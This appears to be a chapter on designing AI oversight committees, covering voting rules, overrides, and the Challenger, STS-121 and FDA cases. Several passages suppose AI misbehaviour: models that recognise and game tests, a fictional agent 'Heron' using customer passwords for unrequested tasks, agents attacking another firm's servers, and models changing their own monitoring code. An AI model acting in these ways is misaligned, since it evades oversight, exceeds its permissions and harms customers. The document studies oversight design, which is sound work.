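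Amodei objects to treating the risk as fixed, because developers can reduce it. Mowshowitz answers that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it, but a committee can account for it by adding a third option, releasing with a safeguard. Suppose the safeguard halves the risk and reduces the benefits by 1. At the average estimate of 1.0%, releasing with the safeguard has an expected loss of 3.5, compared with 5.0 for releasing without it and 4.95 for holding back. The committee would need good evidence that the safeguard halves the risk.

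A committee can use both methods by applying a fixed limit to the gravest harms and the expected-loss calculation to lesser ones. Wrong guesses affect the decision less if members give a range and the committee works out the decision at each end. If both ends lead to the same decision, it doesn't matter who guessed better. If they lead to different decisions, as 0.5% and 3% do, the outcome depends on whether another test is worth the wait and on who bears the burden of proof.

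## Choosing how many objections stop a decision

Members who can't put a number on a risk can still vote, and most oversight bodies settle disagreements that way. In *How to design an AI ethics board*, Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) expect virtually all such boards to decide by voting. Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on what may stay on Facebook and Instagram, decides by a majority of the members present. A company that copies this rule for safety decisions is also choosing how many objections it takes to stop a release, perhaps without thinking about the number.

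### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for majority rule is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published in 1785. A group has to choose between two answers, one of which is correct. The theorem assumes that:

- each member is right with the same probability, which is above one half
- the members' errors are independent, so one member's mistake does not make another's more likely
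- each member votes for the answer they believe is correct.

A majority of an odd-numbered group is then right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority of nine is right 90% of the time and a majority of 25 is right 98%. The effect reverses if members are usually wrong. If each is right 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time.

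Condorcet's theorem concerns how often the group is right, so both kinds of mistake count equally in it. An oversight body usually can't weigh them equally, because going ahead with an unsafe system may do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

### Nine competent members

Suppose nine committee members judge each system independently. Each member objects to an unsafe system with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.2, and 10% of the systems that reach the committee are unsafe. Every member is competent, since each judges most systems of both kinds correctly.

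Bayes' rule gives the odds that a system is unsafe after k of the nine have objected:

odds = (0.1 / 0.9) × (0.7 / 0.2)ᵏ × (0.3 / 0.8)⁹⁻ᵏ

With four objections, the odds are 0.111 × 150 × 0.00742, or about 0.124, a probability of 11%. Stopping is better when the odds exceed C/L, where L is again the loss from a miss and C the loss from a false stop. Four objections therefore justify stopping when L/C exceeds 1/0.124, or about 8. With three objections, the odds are 0.0132, so L/C must exceed about 75.

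The last two columns of the table show, for each number of objections, what happens if the committee stops any system that draws at least that many.

| Objections | Probability that the system is unsafe | Stop once L/C exceeds about | Misses, as a share of unsafe systems | False stops, as a share of safe systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015% | 6,600 | 0.002% | 87% |
| 2 | 0.14% | 700 | 0.04% | 56% |
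| 3 | 1.3% | 75 | 0.4% | 26% |
| 4 | 11% | 8 | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 54% | 0.9 | 9.9% | 2.0% |

Majority rule is the bottom row, because five of the nine members must object to stop a release. After a 5–4 vote to go ahead, the body releases a system that has an 11% chance of being unsafe. Releasing it is the wrong decision whenever a miss is more than about eight times as bad as a false stop, even though all nine members are competent.

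Out of 1,000 systems, 100 of them unsafe, majority rule lets through about 10 unsafe ones and stops 18 safe ones. If three objections are enough to stop a system, fewer than one unsafe system gets through, but the committee stops 236 safe ones. With L at 500 and C at 5, the total loss is about 5,030 under majority rule, 1,650 if four objections stop a system and 1,390 if three do. It rises to 2,560 if two are enough.

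These numbers depend heavily on how common unsafe systems are. If only 1% of systems were unsafe, four objections would justify stopping once L/C exceeded about 89, and three once it exceeded about 830. The right number of objections also depends on the size of the committee. Schuett and colleagues found that most AI ethics boards have between 10 and 20 members. On a board of 20 with members like these, stopping a system at three objections would block 79% of safe ones. With L/C at 100, such a board should require eight objections to stop a system, and it would make fewer mistakes of both kinds than the committee of nine.

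### When members make the same mistake

Members of a real oversight body are unlikely to err independently. They usually read the same test report, so a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test will mislead them all. If they work for the same company, they learned its methods from the same colleagues, and people who saw the risks differently may have left. They may also own shares that rise in value after a successful release, which gives them all a reason to approve the release.

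Suppose the nine members all rely on one report in a quarter of cases, so that they in effect share a single judgement, and judge independently in the rest. Each member is as accurate as before.

| Objections that stop a system | Misses, independent | Misses, partly shared | False stops, independent | False stops, partly shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 7.5% | 56% | 47% |
| 3 | 0.4% | 7.8% | 26% | 25% |
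| 4 | 2.5% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 11% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 15% | 2.0% | 6.5% |

No voting rule that lets a unanimous committee go ahead can reduce misses below 7.5%. When all nine members share a judgement that misses 30% of unsafe systems, nobody objects to the systems it misses, so the number of objections required makes no difference. With L/C at 100, lowering the requirement from four objections to three reduces the expected loss by about 4%, while making the members independent would reduce it by about 70%. A company that has time to change only one of these should work on independence, for example by having a second team run its own tests or by appointing members from outside.

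Adding members who rely on the same evidence helps much less. Krishna Ladha in 1992 and Sven Berg in 1993 extended Condorcet's analysis to correlated votes. As a rule of thumb, n members whose judgements have a correlation of r are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent ones. The correlation in the example is 0.25, so nine members are worth three, and a committee of any size is worth fewer than four.

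Correlation can also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence of safety than a vote with one objection. In the partly shared example, the probability that a system is unsafe is 0.015% after an 8–1 vote to go ahead and 2.7% after a 9–0 vote. One objection shows that the members did not all share a judgement, so the eight approvals count as eight separate pieces of evidence. After a 9–0 vote, the nine approvals may all reflect one shared judgement and count as only one piece of evidence.

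Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* uses this logic to explain a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court that tried capital cases with 23 or 71 judges. If every judge voted to convict, the court acquitted the defendant. In the model, a ruler or another powerful party sometimes captures the court and obtains a unanimous conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. Unanimity is then a sign of capture, while a single dissent suggests the judges were free to disagree.

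AI companies are usually under pressure to release, so unanimous approval deserves suspicion. But copying the Sanhedrin's rule and blocking every unanimous approval would be a mistake, because managers could get around it by asking one loyal member to object. One objection also rarely shows that the other members judged independently. A more practical response to a 9–0 vote is to ask each member what evidence they relied on, and to order a separate test if they all name the same report.

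Pressure can also make members less willing to object. Suppose career worries reduce the chance that a member objects to an unsafe system from 0.7 to 0.5, and to a safe one from 0.2 to 0.1. If it takes four objections to stop a system, the committee now misses 25% of unsafe systems instead of 2.5%. Each objection is also stronger evidence of danger than before, and two of them justify stopping once L/C exceeds about 22. A body whose staff surveys show that people are afraid to speak should therefore require fewer objections, at least until the fear has gone.

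### Giving better judges more votes

Some members may simply be better at spotting danger than others. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out in 1982 how much each vote should then count. If members err independently, both answers are equally likely at the start and both mistakes are equally costly, the group is right most often when a member who is right with probability p has a vote of weight

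ln(p / (1 − p))

A member who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one who is right 70% of the time gets 0.85, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41. A member who is right half the time gets zero, because their vote is no better than a coin toss.

Suppose one committee member is right 90% of the time and the other four are each right 60% of the time. The four have a combined weight of 1.62, less than the expert's 2.20, so the expert should win even if all four disagree with them. The committee would then be right 90% of the time, compared with 79% if each member had one equal vote.

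To use this formula, a company has to know how reliable its members are, which is very hard to learn when disasters are rare. Suppose it wants to tell a member who recognises 90% of unsafe systems from one who recognises 70%. After ten unsafe systems, the weaker member would have a 15% chance of catching at least nine. If 10% of systems are unsafe, the company would need about 100 decisions to see ten unsafe ones, which would take 25 years at four decisions a year. It would also rarely learn whether the systems it held back had been unsafe.

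A company could learn faster by planting test cases, such as models with flaws its researchers deliberately built in, and recording which members notice. This would measure how well members find the kinds of flaw the researchers thought of. Members who are good at finding ordinary software faults may still miss flaws in a model that hides what it is doing.

Whoever sets the weights can also reduce a persistent objector's vote without removing the objector. Without good data, equal votes are safer, and the body can use its members' expertise in the discussion instead. Schuett and colleagues also mention quadratic voting. In its usual form, each member receives a budget for votes, and each additional vote on the same issue uses up more of the budget than the last. This measures how strongly members feel, but a member who feels strongly may still be wrong.

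### When one member can block everyone

Letting any member stop a release can go wrong even when everybody means well, though it may seem sensible when misses do so much harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains why, using a group in which each member can launch an initiative alone. All of them care about the common good, but each estimates the initiative's value with some random error and goes ahead if their own estimate is positive.

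Suppose the initiative is harmful, and its true value is below zero by one standard deviation of the error. A single member would wrongly go ahead 16% of the time. With four members, the chance that at least one does so is about 50%. The most optimistic member decides for the group, and that member is likely to be more optimistic in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

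The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any member can block, because the most pessimistic member then decides. If a release is worth having by one standard deviation, one person with a veto would wrongly block it 16% of the time, and nine people with vetoes would block it 79% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would impede peace talks. Such a veto may come from national interest or from a sincere estimate of the common good, and outsiders cannot easily tell which.

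"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" suggests that members first share their evidence. If they still disagree, a member with a veto should ask what the initiative would be worth if their own estimate were the lowest in the group, since that is when the veto matters. In one version of the paper's model, four people who can each act alone should act only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. By the same reasoning, someone with one of four vetoes should block only if their estimate is at least one standard deviation below zero.

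Deferring to the other members is reasonable for a member who has read the same report as everybody else, but dangerous for one who knows something the others don't, because their approval is then no evidence against the objection. An objector should therefore defer only once the others have understood the objection.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper by Bostrom and colleagues, notes that they concede history does not clearly support their advice to conform. But the reply defends people who act without society's consent, so it has little bearing on vetoes inside a committee.

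Across the industry, the curse works in the opposite direction, making a harmful release more likely. If five companies can each release a similar harmful system, and each misjudges it 16% of the time, the chance that at least one releases it is 58%. Making it easier to block a release within each company would partly correct for this. Even so, giving every member of a company's oversight body a veto is justified only in extreme cases. In the nine-member example, a miss would have to be more than about 6,600 times as harmful as a false stop.

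### Deadlock and absent members

Schuett and colleagues warn that requiring a high majority or quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present) could bias a board towards inaction. Inaction is usually the cautious choice before a release, but once a model is running, it lets the model carry on. If a company needed a two-thirds vote to shut down agents that were attacking another firm's servers, a minority could block the shutdown and let the attack continue.

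The rule should therefore require as many votes to continue an activity as to start it. A model already in use would then need renewed approval after a serious warning, and a minority large enough to block its release could also stop its use. This would give objectors considerable power over a product that customers depend on, so the body should define in advance which warnings trigger a vote.

Absences and abstentions can also change the result. A board of ten that requires a majority of the members present can approve a release with four votes if seven attend. If it requires a majority of all members, four votes are not enough, but any member can then make approval harder by staying away. On a board of nine, stopping a release at three objections has the same effect as requiring seven approvals, unless somebody abstains. With six approvals, two objections and one abstention, the release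 goes ahead under the first rule but not the second. A body that puts the burden of proof on the developer should therefore require seven approvals.

### How unanimity changes the way people vote

Members may vote less honestly when a release needs everyone's approval, so a unanimity rule may be less cautious than it looks. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) analyzes juries that can convict only by a unanimous vote. A juror who doubts the defendant's guilt may reason that their vote matters only if all the others vote to convict, and that the others' combined evidence of guilt would then outweigh their own doubt. The juror therefore votes to convict. If everyone reasons this way, unanimity can produce many wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals, and the chance of convicting an innocent person may rise with the size of the jury.

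A committee that needs nine approvals for a release faces the same problem. A worried member's vote decides the matter only if the other eight approve. If those eight voted honestly, the system has a 0.015% chance of being unsafe, even after counting the member's own worry. With L/C at 100, the member should approve. But the others can make the same calculation, and their approvals then reveal less about what they think. In equilibrium, where no member would gain by changing how they vote, worried members approve about 36% of the time.

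| Rule, with L/C at 100 | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| One objection stops, honest votes | 0.002% | 87% |
| One objection stops, strategic votes | 0.47% | 71% |
| Three objections stop, honest votes | 0.43% | 26% |

When members vote strategically, unanimity does worse than the three-objection rule on both kinds of error. Under the three-objection rule, members have no reason to vote dishonestly, because a worried member's vote is decisive only when two others have objected, and a third objection justifies stopping when L/C is 100. Choosing the right number of objections therefore also makes votes more honest.

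*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested the theory in a laboratory with groups of three and six. Participants had to work out which of two jars had been chosen, one standing for guilt and the other for innocence. Each privately saw a ball whose colour matched the correct jar 70% of the time. Under unanimity, the theory predicted that, of those who saw an "innocent" ball, 31% would vote guilty in groups of three and 65% in groups of six. The actual figures were 36% and 48%. Many people did vote against their own evidence, but the share rose less with group size than the theory predicted.

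The verdicts fitted the theory less well. For groups of six, the strategic calculation implies that about 19% of innocent defendants would be convicted under unanimity and 7% under majority rule. But in the experiment, juries convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could account for both results by assuming that people vote partly strategically and partly at random. Under unanimity, a single stray vote to acquit can block a conviction, so random mistakes protect the innocent. On an oversight body, such mistakes would prevent some misses but also hold back safe systems.

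Real committees talk before they vote, and a split vote need not be final. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts (1997)* adds communication or the possibility of a mistrial to the model. Under certain conditions, jurors then have no reason to vote dishonestly, and unanimity does better than any other rule. An oversight body whose members disagree can approximate a mistrial by ordering another test and then voting again. This should work best when members want much the same outcome, because someone who cares mainly about the release date has less reason to be open in the discussion.

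Whether members vote in sequence or simultaneously seems to matter too. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* reports that people behaved significantly differently under the two procedures, although in theory unanimity causes the same problem under both. As in the experiments on group discussion, participants had little at stake, so these results can't show how much a voting rule would change company directors' votes.

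### Comparing the rules

A designer can also use the nine-member example to compare the main rules available. In this comparison, all nine members, including the safety officer, judge independently and vote honestly.

| Rule for going ahead | Misses | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority (five approvals) | 9.9% | 2.0% |
| Two thirds (six approvals) | 2.5% | 8.6% |
| Three quarters (seven approvals) | 0.4% | 26% |
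| Simple majority, and a safety officer with average judgement can veto | 5.8% | 21% |
| Simple majority, and a safety officer with excellent judgement can veto | 1.0% | 6.0% |
| Separate majorities of five safety members and four business members | 1.4% | 23% |

Requiring a supermajority to proceed is the simplest way to give objections more weight. The Sanhedrin had a mild version of this rule. Dewan notes that the court could acquit by a bare majority but needed a majority of two to convict. The rule only works if it applies to the dangerous choice. If a company required a two-thirds vote to overturn its managers' decision to release a system, it would make objecting harder.

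If a safety officer's judgement is no better than anyone else's, giving that officer a veto produces more misses and more false stops than a two-thirds rule. The officer has to be much better to justify the power. In the table, an "excellent" officer objects to 95% of unsafe systems and only 5% of safe ones. Such people may exist, but a company can't easily verify that it has found one. A veto also concentrates pressure on one person, whom managers can persuade, exhaust or replace. However, one officer can act quickly, even on a weekend, without assembling a committee.

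Separate majorities look unimpressive in the table because they are meant for a different problem. Suppose the four business members never object, whatever the evidence, and the five safety members judge as before. Under a simple majority, all five safety members would have to object to stop a release, and the committee would miss 83% of unsafe systems. A two-thirds rule would still miss 47%. Separate majorities would miss 16%, because three safety members can stop the release however the business members vote. The rule gives no protection if the chief executive fills the safety seats with loyal managers, so someone outside management should appoint the safety members.

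A temporary veto lets a small minority delay a decision without settling it. In the earlier example, holding back a safe system for good counted as a loss of 5 and a two-week wait as a loss of 1. If any two members could force a two-week delay, they would delay 56% of safe systems, for an average loss of 0.56 per safe system. If three objections stopped a system for good, the average loss would be 1.3. But the delay only helps if somebody uses it to run a test or improve a safeguard before the members vote again. As with staff halts, a second delay should require new information.

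Hastings-Woodhouse combines several of these ideas in her 2025 proposal for a government-led AGI project. The project's board would decide lower-risk, reversible matters by simple majority and more consequential, potentially irreversible ones by supermajority. The board would also need a supermajority to let a model pass any of these checkpoints:

- before pretraining starts
- after pretraining, before further training begins
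- before the project uses the model internally
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power.

At each one, the technical team would first have to present a safety case. The proposal also requires a supermajority to resume training after a pause, so a narrow majority can't pause a run to calm the objectors and restart it a week later. This fits well with the temporary halt that any member of staff could call, because a dangerous run stopped by one person could not continue until a supermajority agreed.

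The proposal does not say how large the supermajority should be. In the nine-member example, raising it from two thirds to three quarters cuts misses from 2.5% to 0.4% but triples the false stops. The proposal also lists changes to reporting requirements among the lower-risk, reversible decisions that a simple majority could make. That classification is open to question, because the board could later restore a weakened requirement but could not recover warnings that nobody reported in the meantime.

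A majority that wants to avoid a supermajority rule could describe a release as reversible. The body should therefore classify the common types of decision as reversible or irreversible in advance, when no particular product depends on the answer. If members disagree about a new case, they can apply the stricter rule until they have settled it.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that if a company's directors can override an oversight body's decisions, they might have to reach the same majority as the body did. If the body had blocked a release by 8–1, a 5–4 vote of the directors would then not be enough to allow it.

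The table below matches rules to decisions. Its ranges for L/C come from the nine-member example, so a body that has more members, or reviews a different share of unsafe systems, should recalculate them.

| Reversibility | Severity | Independence of members | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo, such as a supervised trial by a few staff | L/C below about 8 | Members judge largely for themselves | Simple majority |
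| Partly reversible, such as a release through the company's own servers | L/C from about 8 to 75 | Members judge largely for themselves | Two thirds to proceed; any two members can force a two-week delay |
| Hard to undo, such as letting a model change its own monitoring code | L/C from about 75 to 700 | Members judge largely for themselves | Three quarters to proceed |
| Impossible to undo, such as publishing a model's weights | L/C above about 700 | Members judge largely for themselves | Eight of nine to proceed, or all nine above about 6,600 |
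| Partly reversible or worse | L/C above about 8 | Some members have a financial interest in the release | Separate majorities, with outsiders among the safety members |
| Partly reversible or worse | L/C above about 8 | All members rely on the same test report | A test by a second team, then the rule for that severity |
| Waiting could itself do irreversible harm, such as when a model is acting outside its test environment | Any serious harm | No time to find out | Any one person can order a short halt; a supermajority has to approve resuming |

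## Overruling an objection: conditions, records and past results

Unless a body requires unanimity, it will sometimes go ahead while some members still object. Those members may be right, so the body needs a way to limit the damage, notice the mistake and reverse the decision. It should agree on these measures before the release, because afterwards the people who approved the release have a reason to play down the objection.

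### Conditions for an override

An override could follow five steps:

1. Whoever overrules the objection answers each of its reasons in writing. The answer may accept the reason, dispute it with evidence or admit that nobody knows.
2. One named person accepts the residual risk.
3. A higher body receives the objection and the answers before the company acts, and early enough to intervene.
4. The approval covers stated users and uses for a stated period, and it lapses unless the body renews it.
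5. The body agrees on measurable signs that will reopen the decision, and someone outside the project watches for them.

Answering each reason for an objection separately stops managers from rebutting the weakest one and treating the whole objection as settled. "Nobody knows" is a legitimate answer, but a limit on the release should then account for what is unknown. The objector should see the answers and be able to add a reply.

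When nine people sign an approval, each may assume that another has checked the details, so one person should accept the risk by name. That person needs the power to withdraw the system, or the company could use a junior employee as a scapegoat. This person will often be the chief executive, who also gains from the release, so the higher body should receive the objector's own text, not management's summary. If waiting is dangerous, a telephone call can replace the written notice, and the record can follow within a day.

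An expiry date ends a temporary exception by default, when it would otherwise continue until somebody found the time to end it. But members who have to renew the same permission every week will soon stop reading it.

### A one-page override record

The record below concerns a fictional coding agent, Heron, which a company wants to offer to businesses through its own servers. Two of the nine members of the company's oversight body objected and used their right to a two-week delay for more tests. Seven then voted to go ahead.

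| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Release Heron to 2,000 business customers; approved 7–2 on 2 March |
| Objection, in the objectors' words | "Heron may use a customer's passwords for things nobody asked it to do. We put the chance of a serious breach within three months at 2% to 8%." |
| Reason 1: it did this in 6 of 1,000 test runs | Accepted. Passwords now expire after each task. A repeat of the test found no cases in 1,000 runs, so the true rate could still be about 0.3%. |
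| Reason 2: no test lasted longer than two hours | Accepted, and nobody knows how Heron behaves in longer tasks. Tasks will stop after two hours. |
| Reason 3: Heron may recognise tests | Disputed. It behaved the same way in 300 replayed customer tasks. The objectors consider this too few. |
| Residual risk | 0.5% to 2% by the majority's estimate; the chief executive accepts it by name |
| Who bears it | Customers, and people whose data they hold; customers have received a description of the problem |
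| Notice | The board's safety committee received this page and the test records on 3 March; no release before 10 March |
| Limits | No access to payment systems; approval ends on 9 June unless six members vote to renew it |
| Fallback | The company can cut off all access within ten minutes and practised this on 1 March; the previous model remains available |
| Signs that reopen the decision | One confirmed use of a password outside a task; monitoring down for more than an hour; a failure in the eight-hour test due in April |
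| If a sign appears | The head of security withdraws access the same day; six members must vote to restore it |
| Objectors' position | No-go. They ask the safety committee to review the decision. |

Someone should check that the monitoring is likely to detect the signs. Suppose Heron misuses a password in one of every 10,000 tasks and customers run 50,000 tasks a week. A company that checks every task will find about five cases a week. If it checks only 1% of tasks, it has about a 5% chance of finding a case in any week and a 48% chance over the 13 weeks. It would then have about a 52% chance of reaching the renewal vote with a clean record, even though customers had experienced about 65 cases.

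Company lawyers may oppose such a page because it would be damaging evidence after an accident. But if the company had taken the safety objection seriously, the page would also help it show that.

### Challenger, January 1986

Morton Thiokol built the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters for NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the booster segments, and cold made the rubber harder and slower to seal. On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at Challenger's launch the next morning. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), and more hot gas had leaked past a seal on that flight than on any other.

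The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported that Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching below 53°F during a telephone conference that began at about 8:45 p.m. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported them. George Hardy of Marshall said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice, which in effect gave Thiokol a veto.

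Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, questioned the engineers' reasoning. NASA had no temperature limit for the joints, and he thought a new one might hold up launches until April. The data were also mixed, since gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75°F. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, couldn't quantify his worry when asked.

Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the break lasted about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager there, then said they had to make a management decision. He asked Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager decided in favour of launching. They reasoned that the O-rings could survive three times the worst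 erosion seen so far, and that a second ring would seal the joint if the first failed. Boisjoly testified that no engineer spoke in favour of launching and that nobody polled the engineers.

When the conference resumed at about 11 p.m., Kilminster read out the new recommendation. A Marshall manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Afterwards Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, argued again for a delay. NASA's managers told him that this was not his concern but that they would pass on his points in an advisory capacity.

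Mulloy and his manager, Stanley Reinartz, did not pass Thiokol's objection on to the people who would decide whether to launch. At about 11:30 p.m. they telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, to discuss the ships that would recover the boosters. They did not mention the O-rings, because Mulloy thought his own level of management had settled the matter. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore and the launch director were still unaware of the objection when Challenger lifted off at 11:38 the next morning. It broke apart 73 seconds later, and all seven people on board died.

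The launch director testified that he would have stopped the launch if he had known. Officials have every reason to say this after an accident, so we should give it limited weight. But the Presidential Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". An override record would have had to include the engineers' reasons and go to Aldrich. Thiokol sent only a page signed by Kilminster that recommended launching.

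Smaller overrides came before this decision. After seal damage in 1985, the booster project placed a formal constraint on further launches, and Mulloy then waived it six times in a row without the knowledge of Aldrich or Moore, who were more senior. NASA's safety staff could not object at the conference on the evening of the decision because nobody had invited them, as the Presidential Commission noted in a chapter on the "silent safety program".

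A second objection failed that morning because it was unclear. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, worried that ice from the launch tower might damage the vehicle. One of its vice presidents told NASA, "Rockwell cannot assure that it is safe to fly". Rockwell's president later said this meant no, but Aldrich heard only a reservation, and the commission found the statement ambiguous. The ice did not cause the accident, but a form that made each objector choose between "go" and "no-go" would have made Rockwell's position clear.

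### STS-121, July 2006

In 2003 a piece of foam from the fuel tank fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. NASA removed that part of the foam, but on the next flight, in 2005, a one-pound piece fell off another part. NASA removed that part too before the following mission, STS-121. The greatest remaining worry was the ice/frost ramps, which were blocks of foam over metal brackets on the tank. Engineers had found cracks in them, and a replacement design had performed worse than the old one in a wind tunnel.

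The programme classified the danger as "probable/catastrophic", meaning that a disaster was probable over about 100 flights with the old ramps. Harwood (2006) reported in *Officials tell reporters about 'no-go' shuttle launch votes* that no shuttle had flown before with a risk formally rated unacceptable. Wayne Hale, the programme manager, thought the risk too great to accept alone, so he referred it to the agency's leadership.

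NASA's two-day review of the STS-121 launch ended on 17 June 2006 with a poll of senior officials. Kestenbaum (2006), reporting for NPR, put their number at about 20, while the Sun Journal gave about 25. Two voted no-go: Chris Scolese, the chief engineer, and Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety. Outside the poll, a propulsion engineering group drawn from three NASA centres also called the risk unacceptable, according to NASASpaceflight's *Dissent against STS-121 launch was widespread* (2006).

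Michael Griffin, NASA's Administrator, decided to fly. NASA's *STS-121 Post Flight Readiness Review Briefing* (2006) contains his reasons:

- The shuttle had flown 114 times with these ramps, and they had never caused the loss of a vehicle.
- A hurried redesign could make things worse, and the engineers needed flight data to produce a better one.
- Falling foam might prevent the shuttle from returning, but it would not stop it from reaching orbit, where the crew could shelter in the International Space Station.
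- The shuttle would retire in 2010, so waiting would crowd the remaining station flights together and put people under dangerous time pressure later.

The flight record was weaker evidence than it sounds. By the rule of thumb used earlier for clean test runs, 114 flights without a disaster are compatible with a risk of up to about 2.6% per flight. At that rate, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 34% over the 16 flights Griffin expected, but only about 8% over three. His argument therefore depended on using the old ramps for only "a few" flights, as he proposed.

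The two dissenters wrote their positions on the official certificate by hand, and both crossed out a printed sentence of agreement, according to *Opposition to flight hinges on risk to shuttle, not crew* (Harwood, 2006). Scolese wrote "I remain no go based upon potential loss of vehicle" and added that he would not appeal because the crew could shelter in the station. O'Connor wrote that he was no-go and would not appeal, but also that he agreed to proceed, which he later admitted looked contradictory. Their joint *NASA Statement on Decision to Launch Shuttle Discovery* (O'Connor and Scolese, 2006) explained that they wanted the ramps redesigned first but did not see a threat to the crew's safe return. The form would have been clearer with separate spaces for a person's judgement and for whether they meant to appeal.

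O'Connor also told Harwood why there was no second review. A dissent would normally have gone up to the Administrator, Griffin, but he had attended the first review and accepted the risk there. This saved time, but it left the dissenters with nobody at NASA to appeal to who had not already decided the case.

The fallback was serious. The station could support the extra crew for about 82 days, and a second shuttle, Atlantis, could launch a rescue 41 to 47 days after a call. But Atlantis would have used the same kind of ramps, and O'Connor agreed that launching it after foam had damaged the first shuttle would be a hard decision. A company that plans to fall back on an older AI model should check whether that model has the same flaw.

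Discovery landed safely on 17 July. Inspectors counted 96 hits on its underside, compared with 152 on the previous flight, according to Space.com's *NASA: Fewer Heat Shield Dings on Shuttle Discovery*. Foam beside one ramp came off, as NASA described in an August 2006 fact sheet, but it weighed less than the permitted quarter of a pound and broke away late in the ascent. This result fits Griffin's view, but it also fits the engineers' view, because they had never predicted a disaster on this flight.

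NASA then exceeded the limit on the number of flights. In August 2006 it planned to modify the ramps from STS-117, the fourth flight counting STS-121. NASA's *Space Shuttle External Tank ET-128, STS-124*, from 2008, lists no change to them on the flights between STS-121 and STS-120, the sixth flight. The full redesign first flew on STS-124, the ninth. NASA may have had good reasons for each delay. But if Griffin's acceptance of the risk had expired after three flights, somebody would have had to state those reasons and accept the risk again.

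| | Challenger | STS-121 |
|---|---|---|
| What officials recorded | A signed page of reasons for launching, without the engineers' dissent | Two handwritten no-go positions, and the Administrator's reasons in public |
| Who knew | Managers at Thiokol and Marshall, but not those responsible for the launch | The Administrator, who made the decision |
| Fallback | None once the boosters had ignited | Shelter in the station, a possible repair and a rescue shuttle |
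| Who bore the risk | Seven crew members | Mainly the vehicle and the programme, though the crew would have depended on a rescue |

Foam still came off Discovery's tank, but the better records mattered because the dissent reached someone who could weigh it against the fallback and the schedule. Aldrich never heard the objection in his case, so he could not weigh it. The difference in fallback was probably just as important. Griffin said he would have had to think harder about putting a crew on board if they could not have sheltered on the station. Most AI releases put users and bystanders at risk, and these people have no equivalent shelter. The company can cut off access, but that protects them only if it notices the problem in time.

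### How often the FDA departs from its panels

Two spaceflights can't show how overrides usually turn out. The FDA offers larger numbers, because its expert panels vote in public before it decides.

Two studies have compared FDA advisory committee votes with the agency's decisions. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions, 2008–2015*, by Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross, appeared in 2019. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs, 2010–2021*, by Joseph Daval and colleagues, appeared in 2023.

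| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 376 meetings with votes, on all kinds of medical product | 298 votes, on prescription drugs only |
| FDA departed from the panel | 22% | 12% |
| Direction | Three quarters of departures were more restrictive than the panel's advice | The FDA approved new drugs after 33% of negative votes and refused them after 3% of positive votes |

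The studies' findings seem to conflict on whether the FDA is stricter or more lenient than its panels when it departs from their advice. In the first, it was usually stricter. In the second, it was far more likely to overrule a "no" than a "yes" on a new drug. The studies covered different products, which probably explains part of the difference. Timing may matter too, since a drug that the FDA rejects one year and approves the next counts as a departure or as agreement depending on when the researchers check. Neither study alone is therefore proof that regulators override towards caution or away from it.

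Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA departed from a panel's advice more often when the panel was divided. This could mean that decision-makers respect a clear majority, which would reassure someone designing an AI oversight body. It could equally mean that close cases are hard, and that officials disagreed with the panel for the same reasons its members disagreed with each other.

Neither study followed patients to find out whether departures led to more harm. In 2017, Nicholas Downing and colleagues reported how often new drugs in general had safety problems after approval, but they didn't divide the drugs by panel vote. Of the 222 new drugs and biological products that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, 32% later had a significant safety problem, such as a new boxed warning, but only three left the market for safety reasons. Products that the FDA approved shortly before its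 deadline had nearly twice the rate of problems, although haste may not have caused them.

Even a study that compared overrides directly would have too few cases to detect anything but a very large difference. Suppose researchers found 20 drugs that the FDA had approved against a panel's advice. If these were no more dangerous than other approved drugs, the number with later safety problems could still range from about 3 to 11 by chance.

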